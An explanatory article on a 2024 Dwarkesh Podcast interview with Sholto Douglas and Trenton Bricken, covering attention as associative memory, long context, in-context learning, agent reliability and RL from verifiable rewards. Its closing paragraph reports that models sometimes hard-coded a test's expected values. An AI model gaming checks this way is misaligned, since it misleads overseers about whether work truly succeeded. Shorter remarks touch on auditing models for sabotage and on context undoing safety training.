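# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on the Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2024: long context, agents, compute and interpretability

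## Who spoke on the episode, and what did they think intelligence is?

On 28 March 2024, Dwarkesh Patel published a 3-hour-12-minute interview with two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas of Google DeepMind and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic. They discussed large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The guests argued that these models become much more capable when they can take in very long texts, and that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, were held back by poor reliability. They also thought that a shortage of computing power was slowing research, and that researchers could learn to extract and read the concepts inside a model.

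Patel first called the episode "How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind". Patel's transcript carries the later title, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. OpenAI's newest generation at the time was GPT-4, and "GPT-7" stood for a hypothetical model several generations ahead. In the conversation, Patel counted each generation as roughly a hundred times more computing power than the one before, so GPT-7 would use about a million times as much as GPT-4.

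Douglas had worked mostly on inference, which means running finished models for users, and partly on pre-training for Gemini, Google's family of models. He had studied robotics and then joined the consultancy McKinsey, doing his own research from ten at night until two in the morning. An essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that neural networks keep gaining general ability as they grow, persuaded him that scaling up large models was the way to solve robotics. James Bradbury, then an engineer at Google, noticed the questions Douglas was asking online and recruited him. Bricken came from computational neuroscience. He wrote his first paper, on attention and the brain, at 22 in his first year of graduate school. He later joined Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, when it had five people.

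Both were at Anthropic by 22 May 2025, when they returned for Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, and Douglas was by then working on reinforcement learning, or training by reward. They had also joined Patel for a 49-minute question session that March. Patel ended the May episode's introduction with "See you next year for v3", but the Dwarkesh Podcast listings up to 13 November 2026 show no such episode. Bricken has since moved to Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he is getting Claude to audit models for misalignment automatically, according to *Trenton Bricken*, a profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. He was doing this work by January 2026, when he co-wrote *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* with Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026). Douglas is still at Anthropic, and the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) describes him as one of the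 company's key technical leads in *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026).

The transcript of the 2024 episode is good evidence of what Douglas and Bricken believed that March, but much weaker evidence of how models behave. The episode is a conversation among friends. Patel said he had learned much of what he knew about the field from the two guests, so the three shared many assumptions before the recording began. Both guests were paid by companies whose prospects they were judging. Douglas also held back some information. When Patel asked whether Google was simply using the full amount of compute for million-token context, he answered "who knows what Google is doing", and he said there was little he could say about whether training on images improves a model's other skills. The guests quoted papers from memory, and Douglas called one of his own explanations "headcanon".

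### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does arithmetic on those vectors using its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change with the text.

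Pre-training sets the weights. The training program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (Bricken's round figure was 50,000). The program then uses gradient descent to adjust all the weights slightly, making the token that actually came next more probable. Scaling means pre-training with more weights, more text and more computing power.

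Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Bricken compared it to a boat on a river, with small side streams where it can take on extra passengers. The boat stands for the prediction in progress, say for the blank in "the cat sat on the ___", and the side streams stand for the components of each layer. Douglas thought of the residual stream as the model's working memory, like the RAM in a computer.

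Those components come in two types. Feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs, transform each token's vector separately and hold most of a transformer's weights. Attention heads move information between tokens. From the residual stream a head computes a query for the current token, which encodes what sort of information would be useful there. For every token it has available it also computes a key, which the query can match, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The head scores the query *q* against each key *k*, converts the scores to weights that add up to one, and blends the values *v* in those proportions:

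$$\text{output}=\sum_i \frac{e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_j}}\;v_i$$

The number β controls how strongly the head concentrates its weight on the best match. Suppose β is 10 and three earlier tokens have keys whose similarity to the query is 0.9, 0.5 and 0, where 1 is a perfect match. The weights are then about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.01%, so the head returns almost exactly the value of the best-matching token, which is in effect a lookup.

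### Association as the basis of intelligence

Bricken built his view of intelligence on that lookup. When Patel asked where storing information ends and reasoning begins in a model or a brain, Bricken offered the "hot take" that "most intelligence is pattern matching", and said that a hierarchy of associative memories can do a great deal of it. An associative memory returns a stored item when given a similar or related one, such as a name when given a face. Bricken's hierarchy starts with simple associations between objects, which chain together into abstract ones, such as everything a wedding ring stands for.

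He had in mind sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva devised in the 1980s. Each stored memory has an address and a pointer, both strings of *n* zeros and ones, and the distance between two strings is the number of places where they differ. A relatively small number of storage locations, which represent neurons, are scattered through the space of possible strings. To write a memory, the system adds the memory's pointer to every location within a distance *d* of its address. To read, it gathers the contents of every location within *d* of a query and sets each digit of the answer by majority vote.

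Copies of a memory whose address is near the query sit in many of the locations being read, so its pointer gets many votes. A distant memory gets few or none. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, worked out how the vote count falls as distance grows, and found the fall to be close to exponential for the memories near enough to matter:

$$\text{votes}\approx c_1 e^{-c_2\cdot\text{distance}}$$

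If all the vectors have the same length, distance is a linear function of similarity, *n*/2 × (1 − similarity). Substituting this for distance makes each vote proportional to *e* raised to β times the similarity, where β is *c*₂*n*/2. The constants cancel when each vote is divided by the total. The result is the attention formula, with addresses as the keys and pointers as the values.

The result holds if the vectors have equal lengths and β has a suitable value. Standard transformers meet the length condition only loosely, through a rescaling step called layer normalisation. To check whether trained models use suitable values of β, Bricken and Pehlevan examined translation models built on a transformer variant that equalises the lengths of queries and keys. Those models had learned values between 10 and 25, within the range that suits a Kanerva memory built to store many items or to tolerate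 noisy queries. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, they had to infer β indirectly and got broadly similar values. The fit to real models is less certain than the algebra, because this is a fairly weak test: the target range assumes random memories, and what a transformer learns is far from random.

A memory lookup can become something like thought when each result leads to another lookup. If a memory's pointer repeats its own address, the lookup cleans up a noisy query, as in Bricken's example of recognising Patel's face through rain. If the pointer gives another memory's address, the lookup moves on to that memory. With the alphabet stored this way, a query for A returns B, a query for B returns C, and so on through the whole sequence, though no single memory contains it.

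Transformers can do something similar because they have many layers. Bricken gave the example of a first-layer head that attends equally to tokens 1, 2 and 4. The vector it writes is a third of each, and the next layer computes its queries from that mixture. A few layers up, the model is matching combinations of combinations. He also treated the feed-forward blocks as associative memory for long-term facts. Bricken and Pehlevan cite some experimental support for this from researchers who replaced those blocks with a fixed set of learned keys and values without losing performance.

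The mathematics offers the least support for the hierarchy, though. In Kanerva's scheme, someone knows the addresses and pointers in advance and writes them in. In every layer of a transformer above the first, training has to discover the keys and values, and Bricken and Pehlevan listed this as a difference they had yet to reconcile. They showed that one attention step closely resembles one read from an associative memory, but Bricken is conjecturing when he says that a tall enough stack of such reads amounts to most of intelligence.

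A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many lookups it can chain together in one pass, whereas a brain can keep looping. Bricken granted the difference but doubted that it mattered much. He pointed out that people can in principle nest clauses forever but in practice manage five to seven levels, and that a model could have more layers. Patel later raised another way around the limit, which is to let the model write out its intermediate steps, since it makes another full pass for every token it writes.

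### The cerebellum

Bricken also took the idea seriously because of a parallel in the brain. By his account, Kanerva noticed some years after devising his memory model that its circuit resembled the core wiring of the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back of the brain. In the proposed mapping, granule cells are the storage locations, their connections to Purkinje cells hold the memories, and the Purkinje cells add up the votes. Fruit flies have a similar circuit. Bricken found it striking that evolution, Kanerva and the engineers who built transformers had all arrived at nearly the same design.

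On the podcast Bricken called the match "identical", but he and Pehlevan are more careful in their paper. They say that the mapping still lacks a good explanation of what enters and leaves the circuit, or how the incoming signals synchronise well enough for learning to occur, and that it fails to account for how Purkinje cells can store time intervals. They also discuss earlier work that derived attention from a different memory model, the Hopfield network, whose symmetric connections are biologically implausible. If attention can be derived from an implausible model as well as a plausible one, the resemblance alone is weak evidence about what brains do.

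Bricken thought the cerebellum was known mainly for fine movement because researchers had studied what was easiest to study. That role alone would make it an unlikely basis for general intelligence. He mentioned that it is active in almost every brain-imaging task, including one resembling next-word prediction, that damage to it is associated with autism, and that it holds about 70% of the brain's neurons. These facts suggest that the cerebellum does more than control movement, but they don't bear on whether it performs anything like attention.

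### Sherlock Holmes and superintelligence

Patel objected that some intelligence does not look like association at all. He gave the example of Sherlock Holmes, who sees a tattoo and something on a wall and works out who committed the crime. Patel said Holmes is clever because he deduces each step from the last, and asked whether that was just association at a higher level.

Bricken thought Sherlock Holmes's reasoning could be described in terms of a transformer. His Holmes has a very long working memory in which all the clues stay available. A half-formed theory travels along the residual stream while attention heads query the clues and feed-forward blocks supply background facts, and each layer can make a more sophisticated query than the one below. Douglas agreed, saying that a detective reads some evidence, compares it, decides what to look at next, and builds up a picture that comes to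 resemble the suspect. He proposed testing this by giving a model an entire mystery and seeing how it distributes probability over the characters after the words "the suspect is". All three recognized a problem with using the Holmes stories, which are already in the training data along with extensive discussion of them.

This is a reasonable account of how a machine made of lookups could carry out a deduction, but it is weaker support for the claim that association explains deduction. A chain of lookups will run from A to C whether or not C follows from A, and Holmes differs from a bad detective in which connections he has learned to make. By Bricken's own account, much depends on how Holmes forms his queries and keys. If "association" covers any learned rule for deciding what is relevant to what, it covers deduction too, but then it is hard to think of a finding that would count against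 the claim. The guests later relied on different evidence. Patel recalled that models trained on computer code get better at reasoning in ordinary language, and Douglas thought this made sense because code spells out if-then structure that could carry over to other problems.

Patel suggested that superintelligence might be less frightening if intelligence is only association, since even a very advanced system would have to find its associations as people do and could not deduce the laws of physics from one frame of the world. Bricken conceded the point about learning but was still worried. Once software reaches the general intelligence of a person, he said, its owners can copy it hundreds of thousands of times. The copies need no sleep, can have enormous context windows, and might start improving themselves. The first three worries apply whatever intelligence is. Self-improvement is more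 contestable, partly because it takes computing power that may be scarce.

Patel objected that self-improvement would then only mean getting better at association. Bricken answered that this can still be a large gain. Someone who has played many video games picks up a new one quickly, and a practised student gets more from a textbook, because their existing skills help them form new associations faster. He expected models to acquire general features of this kind and apply them in unfamiliar settings, since everything ties back in some way to the same physical world. That would let a system learn far more than a person from the same evidence, but it would still need the evidence, so Bricken answered only part of Patel's objection.

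## Does a longer context make a model more capable?

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens. In *Our next-generation model*, published in February 2024, Pichai and Hassabis, the chief executives of Google and Google DeepMind, announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in up to a million tokens, compared with 32,000 for the first Gemini. Douglas thought people had underrated the change. He told Patel he hadn't appreciated how much smarter a model becomes with "the onboarding problem basically instantly solved" until he worked on long context. A programmer who joins a company needs weeks to learn how its code fits together, whereas a model with a large enough window can read all the code before it starts.

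Douglas denied that short context windows were holding agents back. When Patel suggested that more of a model's learning would happen in context, Douglas compared models to aeroplanes, which fly differently from birds. He said a huge working memory might let them do things people can't, even if it wasn't the key to reasoning.

### Code, needles and a rare language

Douglas's first piece of evidence was a set of graphs in the Gemini 1.5 technical report, which plotted perplexity on computer code. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came at position *t*, then over *N* tokens

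$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\Big)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if guessing among ten equally likely options. Douglas said that giving a model millions of tokens of a codebase improved its predictions as much as a huge increase in model size normally would.

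That is good evidence that the model was using the distant parts of its context, but a larger model and a longer context help in different ways. Code is repetitive, so once a function's definition is in the context, a model can predict the function's name and arguments wherever another file calls it. This gain applies to that codebase, while a larger model should predict all kinds of code better. Onboarding is also about one codebase, so the comparison suits Douglas's point. However, better prediction doesn't show that the model can plan a change across twenty files.

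Google also ran a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model must find one short statement hidden in a long text. Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. Passing this test is close to a minimum requirement, since a model has to find a statement before it can reason about it.

The most striking result concerned Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence in training data. Google's researchers put a grammar manual and some example sentences into the context and asked for translations. Douglas said on the podcast that the model had learned the language "better than a human expert could, over the course of a couple of months". Google's Pichai and Hassabis claimed only that it translated from English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". That person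 was not fluent in Kalamang. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) add in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that the same person rated both the model's translations and their own, which could have biased the comparison, and that the original test sets held only 50 short, easy examples each.

Aycock and colleagues also asked which part of the book the model was learning from. They separated the example sentences and their English translations from the explanations of grammar, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored the model's translations with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

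| Material in the context | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Example sentences only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Reformatted examples, a word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The example sentences make up less than a fifth of the book and account for most or all of the improvement. The whole book leads the examples alone by 3.6 points when translating into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues could explain that by the book's extra vocabulary, and the lead shrank to 0.7 when they laid out the examples more cleanly. They also trained a small translation model on the book's sentence pairs in an hour on a single graphics chip. It came within 0.2 points of Gemini given the whole book when translating into Kalamang, though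 it did worse when translating from Kalamang.

The model did much better with the explanations than with nothing, and Aycock and colleagues say their results don't show that language models can't understand books. When they replaced the book's explanations with a standardised list of grammatical features, which was not much shorter, the model did slightly better at spotting ungrammatical sentences. Still, the Kalamang result seems to come more from using worked examples very well than from learning from a textbook's explanations. This matters a good deal for onboarding, because a company's written documentation is mostly explanation.

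### In-context learning as gradient descent

In-context learning means getting better at a task from material in the context window, with no change to the model's weights. When Patel asked how it works, Douglas described a line of research that treats attention as a form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. He was referring to *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022).

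Suppose a prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, (*x*₁, *y*₁), (*x*₂, *y*₂) and so on, followed by a new input *x*_query whose output is missing. An ordinary statistics program would fit a line *y* = *w* · *x* to the pairs. It could start from *w* = 0 and repeatedly adjust *w* to reduce half the sum of the squared errors. With a step size η, each adjustment is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

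When *w* is zero, the first step gives *w* = η Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The program's prediction for the new input is then

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

This is an attention formula. The new input is the query, the old inputs are the keys, and the old outputs are the values. It omits only the step that exponentiates the scores and makes them add up to one, so it is what researchers call linear attention.

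For example, the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the line *y* = 2*x*, so the right answer for a query of 3 is 6. With a step size of 0.1, the first step predicts 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. At this stage *w* is 1, which gives predictions of 1 and 2 for the known points and errors of 1 and 2. A second attention layer can apply the same formula to those errors, giving 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, and add this to the first prediction to get 4.5. A third layer reaches 5.25. Each layer halves the remaining error, so the prediction approaches 6 without any change to the transformer's weights.

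This arithmetic proves only that an attention layer *could* do gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained small transformers on randomly generated regression problems. A single linear attention layer learned weights that matched the construction after a simple rescaling, and its errors matched those of gradient descent even on inputs from outside the training range. With more layers, the match that Douglas remembered, *n* layers for *n* steps, does not hold, because the trained models did better than plain gradient descent. They behaved like an improved version of it that also transforms the inputs at each step.

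However, the models were small, most of them used linear attention, and each token contained both an input and its output, unlike tokens in ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues relaxed these conditions one at a time. Standard attention still resembled gradient descent, though less closely. When inputs and outputs were in separate tokens, the model's first layer combined them and its second performed one step of gradient descent. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how large models work.

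Researchers dispute whether models trained on ordinary text do anything similar. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared the two kinds of learning in Meta's language model LLaMA-7B. They put up to eight examples of a task in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model (adjusted its weights) on the same examples. The prompted model generally did better, and the two versions favoured different tokens in their predictions. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took hundreds of examples to get results comparable with prompting. Shuffling the examples in a prompt also changes what a language model predicts, whereas gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order.

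These findings are strong evidence against the idea that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald's proposal that attention fits a small model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by fine-tuning a few likely subsets of the weights, but they could not search every subset and concluded that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Theorists have since shown that transformers can implement a range of standard statistical methods in context. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) reviews several of these results and still questions whether plain self-attention suits in-context learning on general tasks. The evidence supports about as much as Douglas claimed when he offered gradient descent as "one way of viewing" in-context learning.

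Bricken saw a danger in the same ability, because a model that learns from its context might learn to behave in ways its safety training was meant to prevent.

### What attention costs

Each token can attend to every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation that attention requires. Bricken recalled that people used to say this quadratic growth made long context windows impossible, until Anthropic released a model with a 100,000-token window in 2023. Douglas thought the worry was overblown because other parts of the network account for most of the computation in a typical large model.

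It is easy to check this by counting operations. Suppose each token's vector has *d* numbers and the text has *n* tokens. Multiplying a vector by a *d* × *d* matrix takes about 2*d*² operations. Each layer does this four times per token, to make the query, key and value and to process the head's output. The feed-forward block, which usually expands the vector to four times its width and shrinks it again, adds 16*d*². For the whole text that comes to 24*nd*². Attention itself compares each query with each key and then blends the values, at about 2*d* operations per pair of tokens for each job, or 4*n*²*d* in all. Therefore

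$$\frac{\text{attention}}{\text{everything else}}=\frac{4n^2d}{24nd^2}=\frac{n}{6d}$$

The two costs are equal when *n* is 6*d*. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a width of 12,288, which puts the crossover at about 74,000 tokens. Douglas later co-wrote an online textbook on scaling, *How To Scale Your Model*. Its chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the crossover at 8*d* because it assumes a feed-forward block with three matrices instead of two.

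Douglas was therefore right about the windows most people were using in early 2024. At 100,000 tokens, attention in a model as wide as GPT-3 takes about 1.4 times as much compute as the rest of the model. But he was praising a window of a million tokens, where attention takes about 14 times as much. Flash Attention saves a great deal of memory by computing attention in chunks instead of storing the full table of token pairs, but the number of operations still grows with the square of the context length.

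He also said that generating text takes less compute than this suggests. A model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. To generate each new token, it computes one query and compares it with the *n* stored keys, so the compute for that token grows in proportion to *n*. The model still has to do the quadratic computation once, when it first reads the prompt. The cache also takes up a lot of memory. In the textbook's example, a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 needs 8 gigabytes of cache for 8,192 tokens. At that rate, a million tokens would need roughly a terabyte. Designers shrink the cache by having several attention heads share the same keys and values.

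Google's engineers ran into these limits. Nikolay Savinov, one of the leads on the long-context project, told Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, that 10 million tokens was already close to the thermal limit of Google's chips. The research group Epoch AI says Google DeepMind chose not to release the 10-million-token version because of its cost.

### Long contexts in 2026

Advertised windows have hardly grown since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists one million, about what Gemini 1.5 Pro offered its first testers. Epoch AI had estimated that context lengths were growing thirtyfold a year, a rate that would have taken windows from one million to 30 million tokens in a year.

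Models have become much better at using long contexts, though. In OpenAI's harder version of the needle test, the model has to find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation. The software vendor CodingFleet (2026) collected scores from earlier in the year for inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5.5 got 74.0%, its predecessor GPT-5.4 got 36.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 got 32.2%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3% over the same range, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog.

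Models find information in a long context more easily than they connect it. The GraphWalks test fills the context with a list of links between points in a network. In one version, the model has to identify which points link directly to a given one, and in another it has to follow the links outwards for several steps. According to Agentpedia, a site that summarised Anthropic's published results, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on the direct-link task at a million tokens but 79.4 on the link-following task. It scored 91.1 on the link-following task at 256,000 tokens, so the extra length lowered its score. Someone using a model to understand a large codebase needs it to be good at both kinds of task.

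### Can context replace learning on the job?

Even a model that uses a million-token context perfectly loses that context when the session ends. Patel raised this when the guests returned in May 2025. He said people improve at a job over months, whereas a model that has come to understand what he wants by the middle of a session "gets totally reset" at the end of it. Bricken suspected that users weren't giving models enough context, or the tools to find it. Douglas was less sure than he had been in 2024. When Patel asked him then whether models learn from context as efficiently as people do, he called the question worth exploring and cited Kalamang. In 2025 he said there was no evidence that models needed as few examples as humans. He said products had so far relied on text, writing down facts about the user and putting them in the prompt. He thought it was an open question whether that would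 be enough or whether a model's weights would have to change for each user.

In an essay the following month, Patel (2025) argued that text would not be enough. He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one only written notes to play from. No notes would be good enough, he thought, because much of what a player knows can't be put into words. Patel had seen a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which summarizes a long session when its context window fills up. Afterwards it would sometimes undo an improvement he and the model had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

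The essay also partly supports Douglas. Patel found that when he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the results, its later suggestions in the same session became good. If the only problem is that this learning is lost when the session ends, a window long enough to hold months of work might solve it. Epoch AI makes this case in detail. It estimates that a million tokens can hold about half an hour of computer use, recorded as two screenshots a second, and that ten billion can hold about eight months. Text needs far fewer tokens. Someone who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks at the speed of speech for six hours a day gets through roughly 35 million tokens in a year. On the saxophone problem, Epoch AI suggests that a model could use idle time to reorganise what it has seen, or could store its experience as a trained KV cache, which might preserve what a written summary loses.

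By the formula above, a model as wide as GPT-3 reading 40 million tokens with ordinary attention would use over 500 times as much compute on attention as on everything else. Epoch AI acknowledges that long contexts need a lot of compute, and also that quality can suffer. In a test that has models run a simulated vending-machine business, some behave erratically and lose large sums well before their context windows are full. Users notice something similar when a model keeps returning to its earlier mistakes and they have to start a new chat.

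Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's essay, thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. He said models were worse at judging whether they had done something well and learned less from each attempt, but were improving at both. He thought it very plausible that better in-context learning would be the main route to learning on the job. He also doubted that difficulty learning on the job was the main obstacle for most tasks, since models were still failing at programming work that takes a person three hours. That example is now out of date, because models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

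So far the companies have mostly improved the text memory. OpenAI describes a feature in Codex, its programming agent, that addresses almost exactly the failure Patel described. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details the notes missed, such as why a particular fix failed. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Programming suits this approach unusually well because most of the important information is already text. In December 2025, Patel forecast that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching people at it could take another five to ten years, according to a quotation in a comment thread on the Dwarkesh Podcast site.

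## What did they think was holding back agents and AI research?

AI agents had not taken off by March 2024. Patel thought this was because models could not keep working at a task for hours or weeks. Douglas blamed a lack of "nines of reliability". A 99% success rate is two nines, and 99.9% is three. An agent has to get many steps right in a row, and Douglas thought GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra failed at individual steps too often to do that.

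### Nines of reliability

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then

$$P(\text{success})=p^{\,n}$$

| Success at each step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Patel asked whether this was just another name for the difficulty of long tasks. Douglas agreed, but thought the low success rate on single tasks was the thing to fix. He said chaining tasks would stop being a problem if that rate were 99% instead of 90%. That holds for a chain of ten tasks, which an agent would then finish about 90% of the time, but not for a hundred, which it would finish about 37% of the time. In general, an agent that succeeds at each task with probability *p* has an even chance of finishing about 0.69/(1 − *p*)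 tasks in a row, which is 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

This is why Douglas thought agents might arrive suddenly. A larger model might predict text only slightly better than its predecessor, yet complete each step of a task correctly 99% of the time instead of 90%. Its success rate on a ten-step task would then rise from about 35% to about 90%.

Bricken connected the argument with research on "emergent abilities", which seem absent from small models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the abruptness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the score is roughly *p*⁵, which stays near zero until *p* is high, while the expected number of wrong digits, 5(1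 − *p*), falls steadily as *p* rises. They gave arithmetic problems to four models of the GPT-3 family and scored the same answers both ways. As the models got larger, the all-or-nothing score jumped on the longer answers, while the number of errors fell smoothly. With enough extra test questions, they could detect that even the smallest model beat chance.

Other researchers dispute how far this goes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already tried partial-credit scores on three tasks and still found abrupt gains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some smooth scores can improve without the model getting better at the task. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a model that always gives option A 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option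 25% gets half that, 0.75, though it knows no more about the questions.

For agents, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an agent that completes nine of the ten steps in booking a flight hasn't booked it. The smooth scores are more useful for forecasting. Douglas and Patel mentioned that OpenAI had tracked GPT-4's success on coding problems on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred shows up as progress.

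The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that errors aren't independent even across the tokens of a sum, though their approximation fitted the results. In an agent, one mistake can lead to others. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early errors raised the later error rate of models that answered directly, while Qwen3, when it reasoned before answering, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn. But an agent that gets 90% of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes is as reliable as one that gets 99% right the first time. This gain isn't guaranteed, because asking a model to check its work can also make it change correct answers to wrong ones.

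### Measuring agents by the length of the task

Douglas complained in 2024 that hardly anyone had properly studied how models' success varies with the length of a task. Academic tests mostly used single problems. He thought SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real issues in software projects, was a step forward, but its tasks took less than an hour. He wanted researchers to sort tasks into minutes, hours and days and measure success at each length, since that would show how much of a job AI could automate.

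METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published something very close to this a year later. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then had models attempt them. For each model they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time *t* that a person needs:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log T_{50}-\log t)}}$$

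*T*₅₀ is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and Kwa and colleagues credited the growth mainly to greater reliability, along with better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

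METR's later estimates give Claude 3 Opus, released the month the episode came out, a 50% time horizon of about 4 minutes. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes, roughly 200 times as long. Some of that growth came easily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

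These data also allow a rough test of the *pⁿ* picture. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of work. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length, and its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, would be 32% of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close to that, with a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon should be about 4 hours 40 minutes, but METR estimated 1 hour 3 minutes.

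METR measured the two models on different versions of its task set, so the comparison is rough. Still, a model that fails a fifth of one-hour tasks and completes half of fourteen-hour tasks can't have a constant failure rate per step. Something besides length must make some tasks hard for it.

### What Douglas changed his mind about

Douglas had reached a similar view by May 2025. When Patel reminded him of the extra nines, he said this was "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting them". He said models could handle great intellectual complexity if the problem was well defined, but struggled when they lacked context, when a change ran across many files, or when they had to work out the task by trial and error. His new rule of thumb was that a model does well at anything with a good feedback loop.

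Bricken kept to the original view. He pointed out that in early 2024 people used models by copying text in and out of a chat window, and he thought a well-prompted model with the right tools could already do far more than most users assumed. In an early demonstration, Anthropic's computer-use system had planned a camping trip for him through a US government booking site. He thought the remaining problem was getting that to work every time.

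The disagreement is partly about words, because missing context makes each step less reliable. The two views differ on whether failures are random. If a model succeeds by luck on one attempt in ten, thirty attempts give it a 96% chance of at least one success, and training can make the good attempts more common. If it doesn't know why a company wrote its code a certain way, all thirty may fail for the same reason. Patel brought up a paper from Tsinghua University that supports Bricken on this point. In it, a model without reasoning training could match the trained version if it had enough tries at each question. Douglas replied that the researchers had probably used little computing power for the reinforcement learning, and that DeepMind's game-playing systems had learned new things from reward alone.

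### Learning from answers a computer can check

Douglas said that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked" between the two episodes. The earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people prefer, but people are poor judges and tend to prefer longer answers. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses problems whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

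This raises reliability directly, at least where a checker exists, but the model must already be somewhat reliable. Bricken had noted in 2024 that a model can't learn from a reward it never earns, and pre-training solved this by giving models enough general knowledge to succeed occasionally. The checks are also imperfect. Douglas said models sometimes worked out what a test checked and hard-coded the expected values.

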